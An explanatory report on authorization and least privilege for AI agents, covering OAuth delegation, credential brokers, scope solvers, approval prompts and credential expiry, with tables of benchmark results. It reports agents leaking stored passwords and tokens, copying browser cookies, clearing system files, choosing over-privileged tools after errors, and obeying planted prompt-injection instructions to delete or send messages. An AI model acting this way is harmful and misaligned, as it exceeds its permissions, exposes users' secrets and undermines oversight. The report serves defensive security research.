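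Microsoft sets limits on agents that its customers cannot override. Its Entra Agent ID service gives each agent an identity in the company's directory, separate from those of employees and ordinary applications. Administrators cannot give an agent the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role, or any custom role. Microsoft also blocks permissions such as control of all user accounts, even if an administrator consents. When an agent works for an employee who is present, Microsoft exchanges the employee's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the employee's delegated permissions, so the employee's permissions still limit what the agent can do.

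Agents are still allowed to hold roles with broad access, including Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which let them manage a whole company's email and shared documents. A company that wants a tighter limit has to set one itself.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an agent identity has no credentials of its own, so a template called a blueprint obtains tokens for it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that a compromise of the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity created from it. If a company creates its support, payroll and sales agents from one blueprint, someone who steals that blueprint's credentials may threaten all three.

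### Delegation to sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. Suppose the support agent confirms the overcharge and leaves the refund to a payments agent. If the support agent forwards its own token, the payments agent receives permissions it doesn't need, such as reading tickets, and the billing system can't distinguish its requests from the support agent's.

Token exchange avoids this. The support agent presents its token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the payments agent to use. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), covers both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation the new token identifies only the employee, so the service cannot see that an agent is involved. Under delegation it also names the agent in the "act" field. After two handovers, the main fields might look like this:

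```json
{
  "sub": "employee-482",
  "aud": "billing.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the payments agent, which is making the request, and the inner one identifies the support agent, which passed the work on.

This record does not by itself make the chain trustworthy. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the path from one exchange to the next.

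Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call the narrowing required at each handover attenuation. If P₁ is what the first agent may do, P₂ what the second may do, and so on, then:

P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃ ⊇ …

The authorization server can enforce this at each exchange, but then every handover needs a request to the server. Some tokens let the holder add restrictions without asking anyone. One such token is the macaroon. The service that issues it has a secret key k and computes a first signature from the token's identifier. Each added restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature:

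sig₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

HMAC combines a key and a message into a signature that nobody can feasibly reverse. The support agent adds the caveat "refunds only", using its current signature as the key, and passes on the new signature but not the old one. The payments agent can add "up to $40" in the same way. It can't remove "refunds only" because it would need the earlier signature, which it can't feasibly work out from the later one. The billing system has the original key, k, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check each caveat.

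Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with automatic selection of scopes to suit the task. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the permissions, but the first selection may still be too broad.

Strict narrowing is also awkward for workflows in which each agent needs different permissions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, describe an insurance claim that passes through four agents. The first reads the customer's policy, the second verifies the incident, the third approves or denies the claim, and the fourth pays. They want the second agent to have no authority to pay. But if each agent can pass on only the authority it holds, the second cannot give payment authority to the third, so the fourth never receives it.

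A company that runs a group of agents needs either a separate grant for each agent or a coordinating agent that holds all the permissions and hands out parts of them. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the coordinator can reach the whole group.

Narrow tokens can also combine to allow more than the user intended. In another example from the same paper, a user lets a travel assistant spend at most 100 units on a trip. The assistant delegates flights to one agent and the hotel to another, and each can make a booking that is valid by itself even though the two together cost more than 100. Enforcing the limit requires a shared running total, and Chen and colleagues found no standard way to keep one when different organizations run the agents.

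A request can also pass through several programs inside one service. If the billing system's programs pass the agent's access token among themselves, an attacker who finds it in a log could use it to request a larger refund. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes transaction tokens to prevent this. The billing system can exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to a single $40 refund, so anyone who copies the new token cannot change the amount or use it for another refund.

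### What agents break in OAuth's model, and the drafts that respond

OAuth is designed for a person who approves access at the moment they want something done. Chen and colleagues describe a case where this fails. On Monday, Alice asks an assistant to plan a picnic. On Tuesday, the assistant has found a park and needs permission to book it. Alice sees a request to grant "parks.book" and "calendar.write" with no mention of the picnic, and she may reasonably suspect phishing. She can approve or refuse, but OAuth gives her no standard way to ask which park it is or what it costs.

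More detailed permissions help only in part. Rich Authorization Requests can restrict a grant to a payment of $50 to a named recipient, but the client has to know the amount and recipient when it asks, and an agent often learns them partway through the task. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the user first approve a limit, such as $100 for picnic supplies, and having the authorization server check each later request against it.

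OAuth's other assumptions cause trouble too:

- **Stable clients.** With DPoP, an agent that creates sub-agents for a few seconds each would need a new token for each one's key, perhaps with a request to the authorization server each time.
- **Existing trust.** A manufacturer's purchasing agent may contact a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. The supplier has to establish which company and employee the agent represents, but current methods for crossing between organizations require them to have arranged trust beforehand.
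- **Single tokens.** OAuth's standard revocation request cancels one token, while a user who abandons the picnic wants to cancel everything connected with it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has several drafts that address these problems, and the one by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along. The working group on workload identity, which deals with how programs prove who they are, adopted it, and by September 2026 a working-group draft called "draft-ietf-wimse-aims" had replaced it. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but approval as a standard may still be far off.

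Other proposals come from individuals or small groups and have less standing. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who acts for whom across several token types. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to record the chain. Kumar (2026) combines narrowing access at each exchange with sender-constrained tokens, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) joins cross-domain identity, evidence of consent and multi-step delegation. These proposals overlap a good deal. A company that builds a delegation chain must now pick a format that other vendors' services may not support.

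The drafts also disagree about how much is missing from existing standards. Kasselman and colleagues think that companies can meet most needs by combining them. Chen and colleagues see fundamental mismatches. Ibrahim and Li argue that a token's fixed contents can't express permissions that depend on changing conditions, so they would have the service evaluate the current chain of delegations at each request. Kasselman and colleagues seem right about a support agent that works for one employee inside one company, since a single token exchange and a narrow scope are enough. Their argument is weaker for long tasks, because they concede that the protocol they suggest for asking a user's approval fits poorly when the need arises partway through.

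### Credential brokers

These limits help little if the agent reveals its credentials. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to credentials, because anything in its context may appear in its output. An OAuth client can meet this requirement by attaching the token to requests itself.

A credential broker goes further and keeps the real credentials out of the agent's program as well. For the $40 refund, a broker could work like this:

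1. The model chooses an operation and its arguments: refund, invoice 8842, $40. There is no key in the request.
2. The agent's program sends the request to the broker.
3. The broker checks it against the session's grant.
4. If the grant covers it, the broker adds the credential and sends the request to the billing system.
5. The broker returns the result without the credential.

Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems. MiniScope handles an agent's requests within a session without showing the agent any reusable credentials. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation, and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only the operation that matches that description.

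A broker can also impose limits that a service does not offer. Chen and colleagues describe a note-taking service with no authorization server, whose users can connect an agent only by copying a permanent, all-or-nothing API key into the agent's settings. A broker could hold that key and pass on only requests to create notes. The key would still grant full access, so the broker would become a target for attackers.

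Tests by Okta, which sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, show what can happen without this separation. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports that agents sometimes disclosed stored passwords and tokens. In one case, an agent running on a small model without the usual safety training typed them into an ordinary web form. Agents on mainstream models refused more often, but some still disclosed secrets, including one that revealed a token and then warned the user that doing so was unsafe.

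NordLayer, which sells network security, found a coding assistant that needed one token but repeatedly read a whole file of company passwords. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the assistant sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. These tests and anecdotes come from a vendor and don't establish how often agents leak secrets, but they do show that an agent can leak one without being asked.

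In NordLayer's other case, a company's official connection appeared to block an assistant from internal documents, but an employee got around this with a separate API token. A broker likewise restricts an agent only if the agent has no other route to the service. It also adds the credential to any harmful request that the session's grant allows.

### Agents that use a browser or a screen

Some agents operate software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. This lets them use applications that offer no suitable API. But when an employee logs in to a website, the site usually leaves a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it with every later request. An agent working in that browser inherits the whole login. No token limits it to reading invoices, and the website has no agent identity to check. The intersection shrinks to:

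E = U ∩ R

Sharing a login with an agent can also hurt the person who owns it. Chen and colleagues describe a research assistant that downloads hundreds of papers through its user's subscription. The database flags this as a possible attack and locks the account, which shuts the user out too. They also point out that an agent can click "Approve" on a consent page, so a click no longer proves that a person agreed. They propose that the person confirm on a phone or with a fingerprint.

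A company can restore a limit on the agent's access by giving it a restricted account. The account might have a role that can view invoices and issue small refunds, and the agent would use a browser logged in to that account alone. This works with any application that has suitable roles, but it is less precise than a narrowed session because few companies would create a new account and role for each ticket. The trainee's problem also returns if several employees share the agent.

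The agent must also have no access to the employee's own browser. In one of Okta's tests, the computer's browser was logged in to the social network X, but the agent opened a separate browser profile that was not. The agent then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the first browser into the second. The attempt failed for technical reasons, not because a permission blocked it. Running the agent on a separate machine, or under an operating system account that cannot read the employee's files, would prevent this kind of copying.

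Researchers have also tried to add finer permissions to the browser and the application. According to Zhou and Zhang, ceLLMate intercepts the requests that a browser sends to websites. When the agent clicks "Refund", the browser sends a request with an invoice number and an amount, so a rule applied to that request could block any refund over $40, whatever appeared on the screen. AC4A instead maps each operation in an application to the permissions it requires and can then check whether the agent has them. Both could restore something like S to the intersection without the website's owner changing anything.

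These controls require somebody to know what each request or operation does. For example, a rule that recognizes refunds by their web address may miss them after the vendor redesigns the site. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that such systems are only as precise as the match between their policies and the requests they control.

An agent that controls a whole desktop can also reach local files and other programs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the agent, to be helpful, also tries to clear system files. OAuth doesn't govern permissions on the user's own machine, so developers often install such agents with all the user's rights. Running the agent under an operating system account that can change only the downloads folder would stop it from clearing system files.

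## Who works out which permissions a task needs, and how well?

The session's grant, S in the intersection rule, protects a company only if it is well chosen. Once ticket 311 is finished, it is obvious that the agent needed permission only to read one invoice and refund up to $40 against it, but this is harder to work out before the agent starts. An administrator can fix a role in advance, a program can compute the smallest sufficient set of permissions, a language model can propose a set, or the user can approve each request as it arrives.

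### Roles fixed in advance

An agent with the "refund clerk" role holds the same permissions for every ticket, so the role has to include whatever permissions the most demanding ticket needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for fixed roles because nobody could reassign an employee's permissions for each task. But an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so a system could work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

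An administrator who suspects a grant is too broad can also remove a permission and see what breaks. *Aletheia* (2026) automates this for the rule files that set out how coding agents should work in a software project. It runs the same task with and without a permission that a rule requires, and flags the rule if the task still passes its tests without the permission. The tests must be based on the intended task, because if they also checked for a file upload that only the rule requires, the upload permission would always look necessary.

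### How MiniScope computes the smallest set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the administrator's judgment with a calculation. It starts from each application's public OAuth documentation, which lists the API methods (single operations, such as "delete message") that each scope allows. If scope 2 allows every method that scope 1 allows, MiniScope places scope 1 below scope 2. Comparing every pair this way produces a hierarchy with the broadest scopes at the top.

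A scope's name is a poor guide to its place in the hierarchy. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading events sounds broader than one for reading public events, but the second allows more methods. Many methods also accept any of several scopes. Of Google Calendar's 37 methods, 24 have more than one path through the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can produce a combined set that is broader than necessary.

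Suppose the billing system offered these four scopes, and the agent's plan for ticket 311 consisted of "get invoice" and "create refund":

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| invoices:read | Get, list and search invoices | 3 |
| refunds:manage | Create, list, amend and cancel refunds | 4 |
| support:basic | Get invoice, create refund, get customer, add note, send receipt | 5 |
| billing:full | All 20 methods in the billing system | 20 |

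MiniScope sets a scope's cost to the number of methods it allows. Let x₁ to x₄ stand for the four scopes in order, each equal to 1 if the solver selects that scope and 0 if it does not. The solver then has to

minimize 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃ + 20x₄

subject to

x₁ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1 (some selected scope allows "get invoice")

x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1 (some selected scope allows "create refund")

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives invoices:read and refunds:manage, with a total weight of 7. The solver finds that support:basic covers both calls with a weight of 5. The problem is an integer program because its variables must be whole numbers. If the agent already holds some scopes, the solver fixes their variables at 1 and looks for the addition with the lowest weight.

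MiniScope combines the solver with a session and a credential broker:

1. When a session starts, MiniScope copies the user's permanent permissions into a temporary record and gives the agent a session token.
2. The agent submits its plan, and the solver finds which scopes are missing.
3. The user answers a prompt with "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow".
4. The agent attaches the session token to each tool call. MiniScope checks the call against the session's permissions and, if they cover it, forwards the call with the user's real credential.
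5. When the session ends, MiniScope discards the temporary record. Only the permissions that the user chose to "always allow" survive.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent already has read access, and its new plan includes sending and deleting, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. An attentive user will notice that they didn't ask for a deletion.

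The solver alone would not have stopped this, because it computes the smallest set of permissions for whatever plan the agent submits, even if the agent has been manipulated. The protection comes from the user's answer or from a limit the company has set elsewhere. MiniScope also can't restrict arguments within a scope, such as the size of a refund.

### MiniScope's results

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom, with 32 to 247 methods each. They had no real users' requests, so they had a language model write synthetic ones, ranging from single calls to workflows across three applications. For comparison, they gave five language models the plan and the scope documentation and asked for the least privileged scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the optimal set in 70–83% of cases, and the open models Qwen3-30B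 and Llama-3.1-70B found it in 20–34%.

The proprietary models usually chose enough scopes to do the task, but often too many. Depending on the type of request, GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more methods on average than the solver's, and Qwen3's allowed 28–119% more. Models did well where each method belonged to one scope, as in Dropbox, and badly in deep hierarchies such as Google Calendar's. But these scores favor the solver because the researchers defined its answer as the optimum.

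The solver and the permission checks added 1–6% to the agent's running time, not counting the time a user spends reading prompts. Asking GPT-5 for the scopes instead lengthened tasks across several applications from about 5 seconds to about 20 and added roughly $0.063 to the cost of each request.

To estimate the burden on users, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail use. The simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautiously they answered. One of them, played by a language model, saw a quarter as many prompts as it would under a system that asks about each method separately. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't measure whether users would read the prompts.

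The solver was also useful for auditing. Zhu and colleagues ran it on the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach outside services, and found that six requested more than their own tools needed as of December 2025:

| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods under the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
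| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised read-only tools but requested permission to change and delete emails and events. In Claude's Google Drive connector, the scope that allowed changing and deleting files was optional.

### When there is no single smallest set

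In the billing example, the solver chose support:basic over the other two scopes because it allows five methods instead of their combined seven. But those five aren't a subset of the seven, since support:basic lets the agent look up customers and the other two scopes don't. They let it cancel refunds instead. A company worried about customer data might reasonably prefer them.

A grant of permissions is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only a proper subset of its operations. A task may have several minimal grants, none of which includes all the operations of another. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish.

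Xu generated tasks from how each company groups its own operations. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business software, had no unique smallest grant. The figure for Google was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to Google's finer scopes. No public record shows which tasks real agents perform, so they may meet these cases more or less often.

One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, its data analysis service. Two grants are minimal:

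| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

A company that fears leaks would choose the first, and one that fears damaged data would choose the second. (Xu infers whether a method changes data mainly from the type of web request, which may be why a scope named "read-only" appears to allow changes.) MiniScope's cost rule would select bigquery because it allows fewer methods, but the user would not learn that another minimal option existed.

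A single privilege score isn't enough to choose between minimal permissions either. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. It gives a 4 to two minimal permissions for listing and creating OAuth permission grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each accept a particular kind of request) and the other reaches 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This seems right for an administrator setting up an agent, but an employee processing a refund is unlikely to want to compare two scope sets.

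Xu's results are more encouraging for MCP's step-up authorization, in which the agent requests scopes as it needs them. Xu tested a program that took the narrowest available scope at every step in 23,448 synthetic workflows, each within one Google API. At least 98.8% of the time, the program finished with the smallest grant that covered the whole workflow. The test didn't cover permissions left over from earlier tasks.

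### Asking a language model to propose the permissions

Language models are better at choosing permissions when someone else has prepared the options. Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told them to choose the one with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Even so, in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. In a separate test, the lists contained only minimal grants. The models picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% when Xu added the number of operations each grant allowed. A company that relies on a model for this choice should therefore supply the operation counts.

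Without such a list, the model has to predict which permissions the task will need. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, gave models 120 realistic tasks in a computer terminal and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Frontier models often left out permissions the task required and granted others that it didn't use or that exposed sensitive files. Just making the models stricter or more lenient would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. More reasoning didn't help, and led each model to make its own kind of mistake more consistently.

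Splitting the job into two steps helped. The model first simulated the task and listed every permission the task might need, then checked whether each one was necessary. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

Other systems aim for still narrower permissions. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, derives permission for one exact operation, such as transferring $100 to Bob, from the wording of the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a request can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may lead such a system to request broader permissions than the user intended. It also argues for measuring wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. By that standard, the 15.8% gain matters as much as the fall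 in attacks, since employees tend to work around a system that keeps blocking legitimate work.

### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

The agent's choice of tool matters even with a good solver. If the agent plans to correct an invoice with a database administrator's tool, MiniScope will compute the smallest set of permissions that tool needs.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench to test these choices in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools that can all complete the task, but three have more privilege than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, with its checks and audit log, or write directly to the employee database. The less powerful tools return temporary errors, such as maintenance downtime, and the agent has up to five turns. Yang and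 colleagues counted how often the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the less powerful ones.

Six of eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors often triggered this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 48 others after one or two less powerful tools had failed.

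Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. After such training, Ministral-8B's score for harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is plausible, since updating a manager's name doesn't look harmful, whichever tool the agent uses.

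*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tests simpler remedies on eight models with the same scenarios. One remedy labels each tool's description with its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Another instructs the agent to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The paper also tests both remedies together and, separately, labels that give an irrelevant response time.

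Privilege labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the irrelevant labels reduced it on none of the models by a measurable amount. But the benchmark's measure makes privilege labels look better than they are. It doesn't count a powerful tool once the agent has tried all three others, even though each of those would have worked on a second call. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted how often the agent finished the task without any powerful tool:

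| Model | Premature use, no help | Premature use, labels and instruction | Finished safely, no help | Finished safely, labels | Finished safely, instruction | Finished safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
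| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

For most models, labels alone only delayed the use of a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels or the instruction tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

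Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores low in the last four columns because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is inconvenient for the user, but it isn't a misuse of privilege. Neither study tested newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Parkinson and colleagues used only to draft the labels.

Training for the specific habit has a larger effect, but it may not carry over to other settings. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to exhaust the less powerful tools first, which cut its rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks of their own. On new tasks in the same environment, it completed 98.5% without exceeding its authority, up from 64.4% before training. But its rate on ToolPrivBench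 with the default prompt barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. That rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction, only after training on another 400 tasks, half of them in ToolPrivBench's style.

An instruction and accurate labels take little effort to add, so a company may as well use both. The agent can still pick the wrong tool, however. Parkinson and colleagues present labels as a complement to systems such as Progent, which enforces written policies on tool calls outside the model.

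### Approval prompts and consent fatigue

MiniScope, MCP's step-up procedure and many coding agents all leave the final decision to a person. After too many prompts, people tend to approve without reading, which is called consent fatigue. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's figure that users accepted about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. The figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most of those requests may have been reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading it as trust either, since repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver.

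*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It analyzes 290 user reports of agents harming files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show the user what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. These reports describe cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

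*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether deciding permissions in advance works better than deciding under pressure. Its 113 participants had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

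The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Asking about every action blocked the most overreach, but some users of coding agents face hundreds of prompts in a session rather than 18, so the result may not hold for a full working day.

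Anthropic responded to the 93% figure by letting a model approve routine actions. According to Tu and Tu, Anthropic found that the model missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped, and outside researchers measured a miss rate as high as 81% in a stress test. Such a model can reduce interruptions, but a company shouldn't depend on it to stop a large refund.

Improving permission prompts may help more than reducing their number. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Options, Not Clicks* that "Always allow" usually covers a whole tool, so a user who chooses it for one file search also approves searches of every other folder. Their system, ConLeash, offers limited permissions, such as searching only one project folder, and asks again when the agent crosses the limit. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, it let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught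 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's earlier consent. In a user study, 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted "Always allow" for a whole tool in the comparison system. Fifteen of them preferred ConLeash, although this doesn't show that they made safer decisions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt could also tell the user whether an action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing what the pending action would accomplish together with the earlier ones, because an action that looks harmless can complete a series that the user forbade. For the support agent, such a prompt might read "refund $40 to this customer, who has already received $440 today" instead of "allow refund?".

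## Why does a short-lived credential expose less than a long-lived one?

The harm a credential can do depends on how much it can reach and how long it works. Narrower permissions limit its reach, and expiry limits how long it works. Time matters even when a company has chosen the permissions well. The smallest grant that covers ticket 311 includes a $40 refund, and an agent that receives the whole grant at the start can issue the refund while it is still reading the customer's message.

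### Measuring exposure over a task

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, combine reach and time in one measure. At each step of a task, they count the permissions that the agent could use but that the step doesn't need. The sum of these counts is the capability-step exposure (CSE). If Aₜ is the set of permissions within reach at step t, Pₜ is the set that the step needs, and the task has T steps, then:

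CSE = |A₁ \ P₁| + |A₂ \ P₂| + … + |A_T \ P_T|

Here |A \ P| is the number of permissions in A that are not in P. Leftover privilege, which the paper calls residual privilege debt, is the number of permissions the agent can still use after the last step.

The paper works through a three-step task in which each step needs one permission. Ticket 311 has the same structure, because the agent reads the ticket, reads the invoice and issues the refund. The table shows what the agent can reach at each step under three policies, with the number of unneeded permissions in brackets.

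| Step | Everything granted at the start | Granted when first needed, then kept | Granted for one step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Ticket, invoice, refund (2) | Ticket (0) | Ticket (0) |
| Read the invoice | Ticket, invoice, refund (2) | Ticket, invoice (1) | Invoice (0) |
| Issue the refund | Ticket, invoice, refund (2) | Ticket, invoice, refund (2) | Refund (0) |
| **Total exposure** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
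| **Leftover privilege** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

MCP's step-up authorization resembles the middle policy, since the client requests its earlier scopes again along with each new one. Granting permissions only as they are needed halves the exposure, but the agent still finishes the task with as many permissions it no longer needs as if it had received them all at the start.

The gap widens as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps and each needs a different permission, granting every permission at the start gives an exposure of n(n − 1), and granting each one when it is needed gives half that. For a ten-step task, the totals are 90 and 45. If an agent keeps every permission it receives during a long task, its exposure therefore grows much faster than the number of permissions it holds.

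### What CreepScope's experiments found

Yu and colleagues wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. They replayed fixed sequences of actions, without a language model, under the three policies above and a fourth, full access, which gave the agent every permission in the workflow's domain.

| Policy | Mean exposure | Part due to permissions the agent had finished with | Mean leftover privilege |
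|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Granted when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Granted for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the agent to the permissions its task needed removed 91.33 units of exposure. Granting permissions later removed another 13. The last 13 came from permissions the agent had finished using, and only expiry removed those. These results follow from the definitions and the way the researchers built the workflows, so they show what each policy can remove but aren't estimates of exposure in real companies.

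In a second experiment, a small open model, Qwen2 7B, chose the actions in a simulated mail task. It had to read a message, draft a reply, send the approved reply and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 episodes, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved reply was sent contained a planted instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to obey every time. The second message was sent in all 9 episodes under the three policies that kept the sending permission active, and in none of the 3 under step-by-step expiry. The model completed the required steps in all 24 episodes, including the 3 in which the second message was refused.

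The step-by-step policy relied on an oracle, a perfect record of which permission each step needs, which a real system would lack. The language models tested on identifying those permissions often left out necessary ones and added unnecessary ones. The experiment also covered only one model, one task and one planted instruction. Its three repetitions of each condition produced identical actions, so the 9 of 9 result is closer to one repeated observation than to nine independent ones.

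The timing of the attack also favored expiry, because the planted text arrived just after the agent had finished sending. If the text had arrived one step earlier, it might have redirected the approved reply, because the simulator generally checked a permission's name but not its arguments.

### How long a thief can use a stolen credential

CreepScope leaves out theft, but the same two quantities apply. Suppose a credential works for a time L, and a thief copies it at a random moment t during its life. The thief then has L − t left, which on average is:

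(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A thief can therefore use a stolen 90-day key for 45 days on average, or 64,800 minutes. A stolen 10-minute token works for 5 minutes on average, so the key's exposure lasts 12,960 times as long. Narrowing the token's scope multiplies the difference. In the hypothetical billing system, full access allows 20 methods and the invoice-reading scope allows 3. A 90-day key with full access therefore exposes 20 × 64,800 = 1,296,000 method-minutes, while a 10-minute token for reading invoices exposes 3 × 5 = 15.

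These averages apply only if nobody notices the theft and it happens at a random point in the credential's lifetime. If the company discovers a stolen 90-day key after two hours and revokes it, the thief has had two hours of access instead of 45 days. A short lifetime helps most when a thief finds a token in old logs, such as last month's, because the token has already expired. It does little to stop malware on the agent's machine, which can copy each new token as it arrives until somebody removes the malware.

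A stolen refresh token can remove the benefit of short-lived access tokens entirely by making exposure depend on the grant's lifetime instead. Unless rotation exposes the theft or the token is sender-constrained, a thief with a refresh token from a 90-day grant can keep getting new access tokens for 45 days on average, even if each one lasts only 10 minutes.

OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting", as Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*. This draft from the IETF's OAuth working group would let an authorization server tell the client how long a refresh token may go unused and how long the user's authorization lasts. In Watson's example, the client must refresh at least every 7 days and the user has granted access for 10 days. A thief who refreshes every day never reaches the 7-day limit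 but loses access on day 10. For an agent that handles single tickets, a company could limit the authorization to minutes.

### Expiry and revocation

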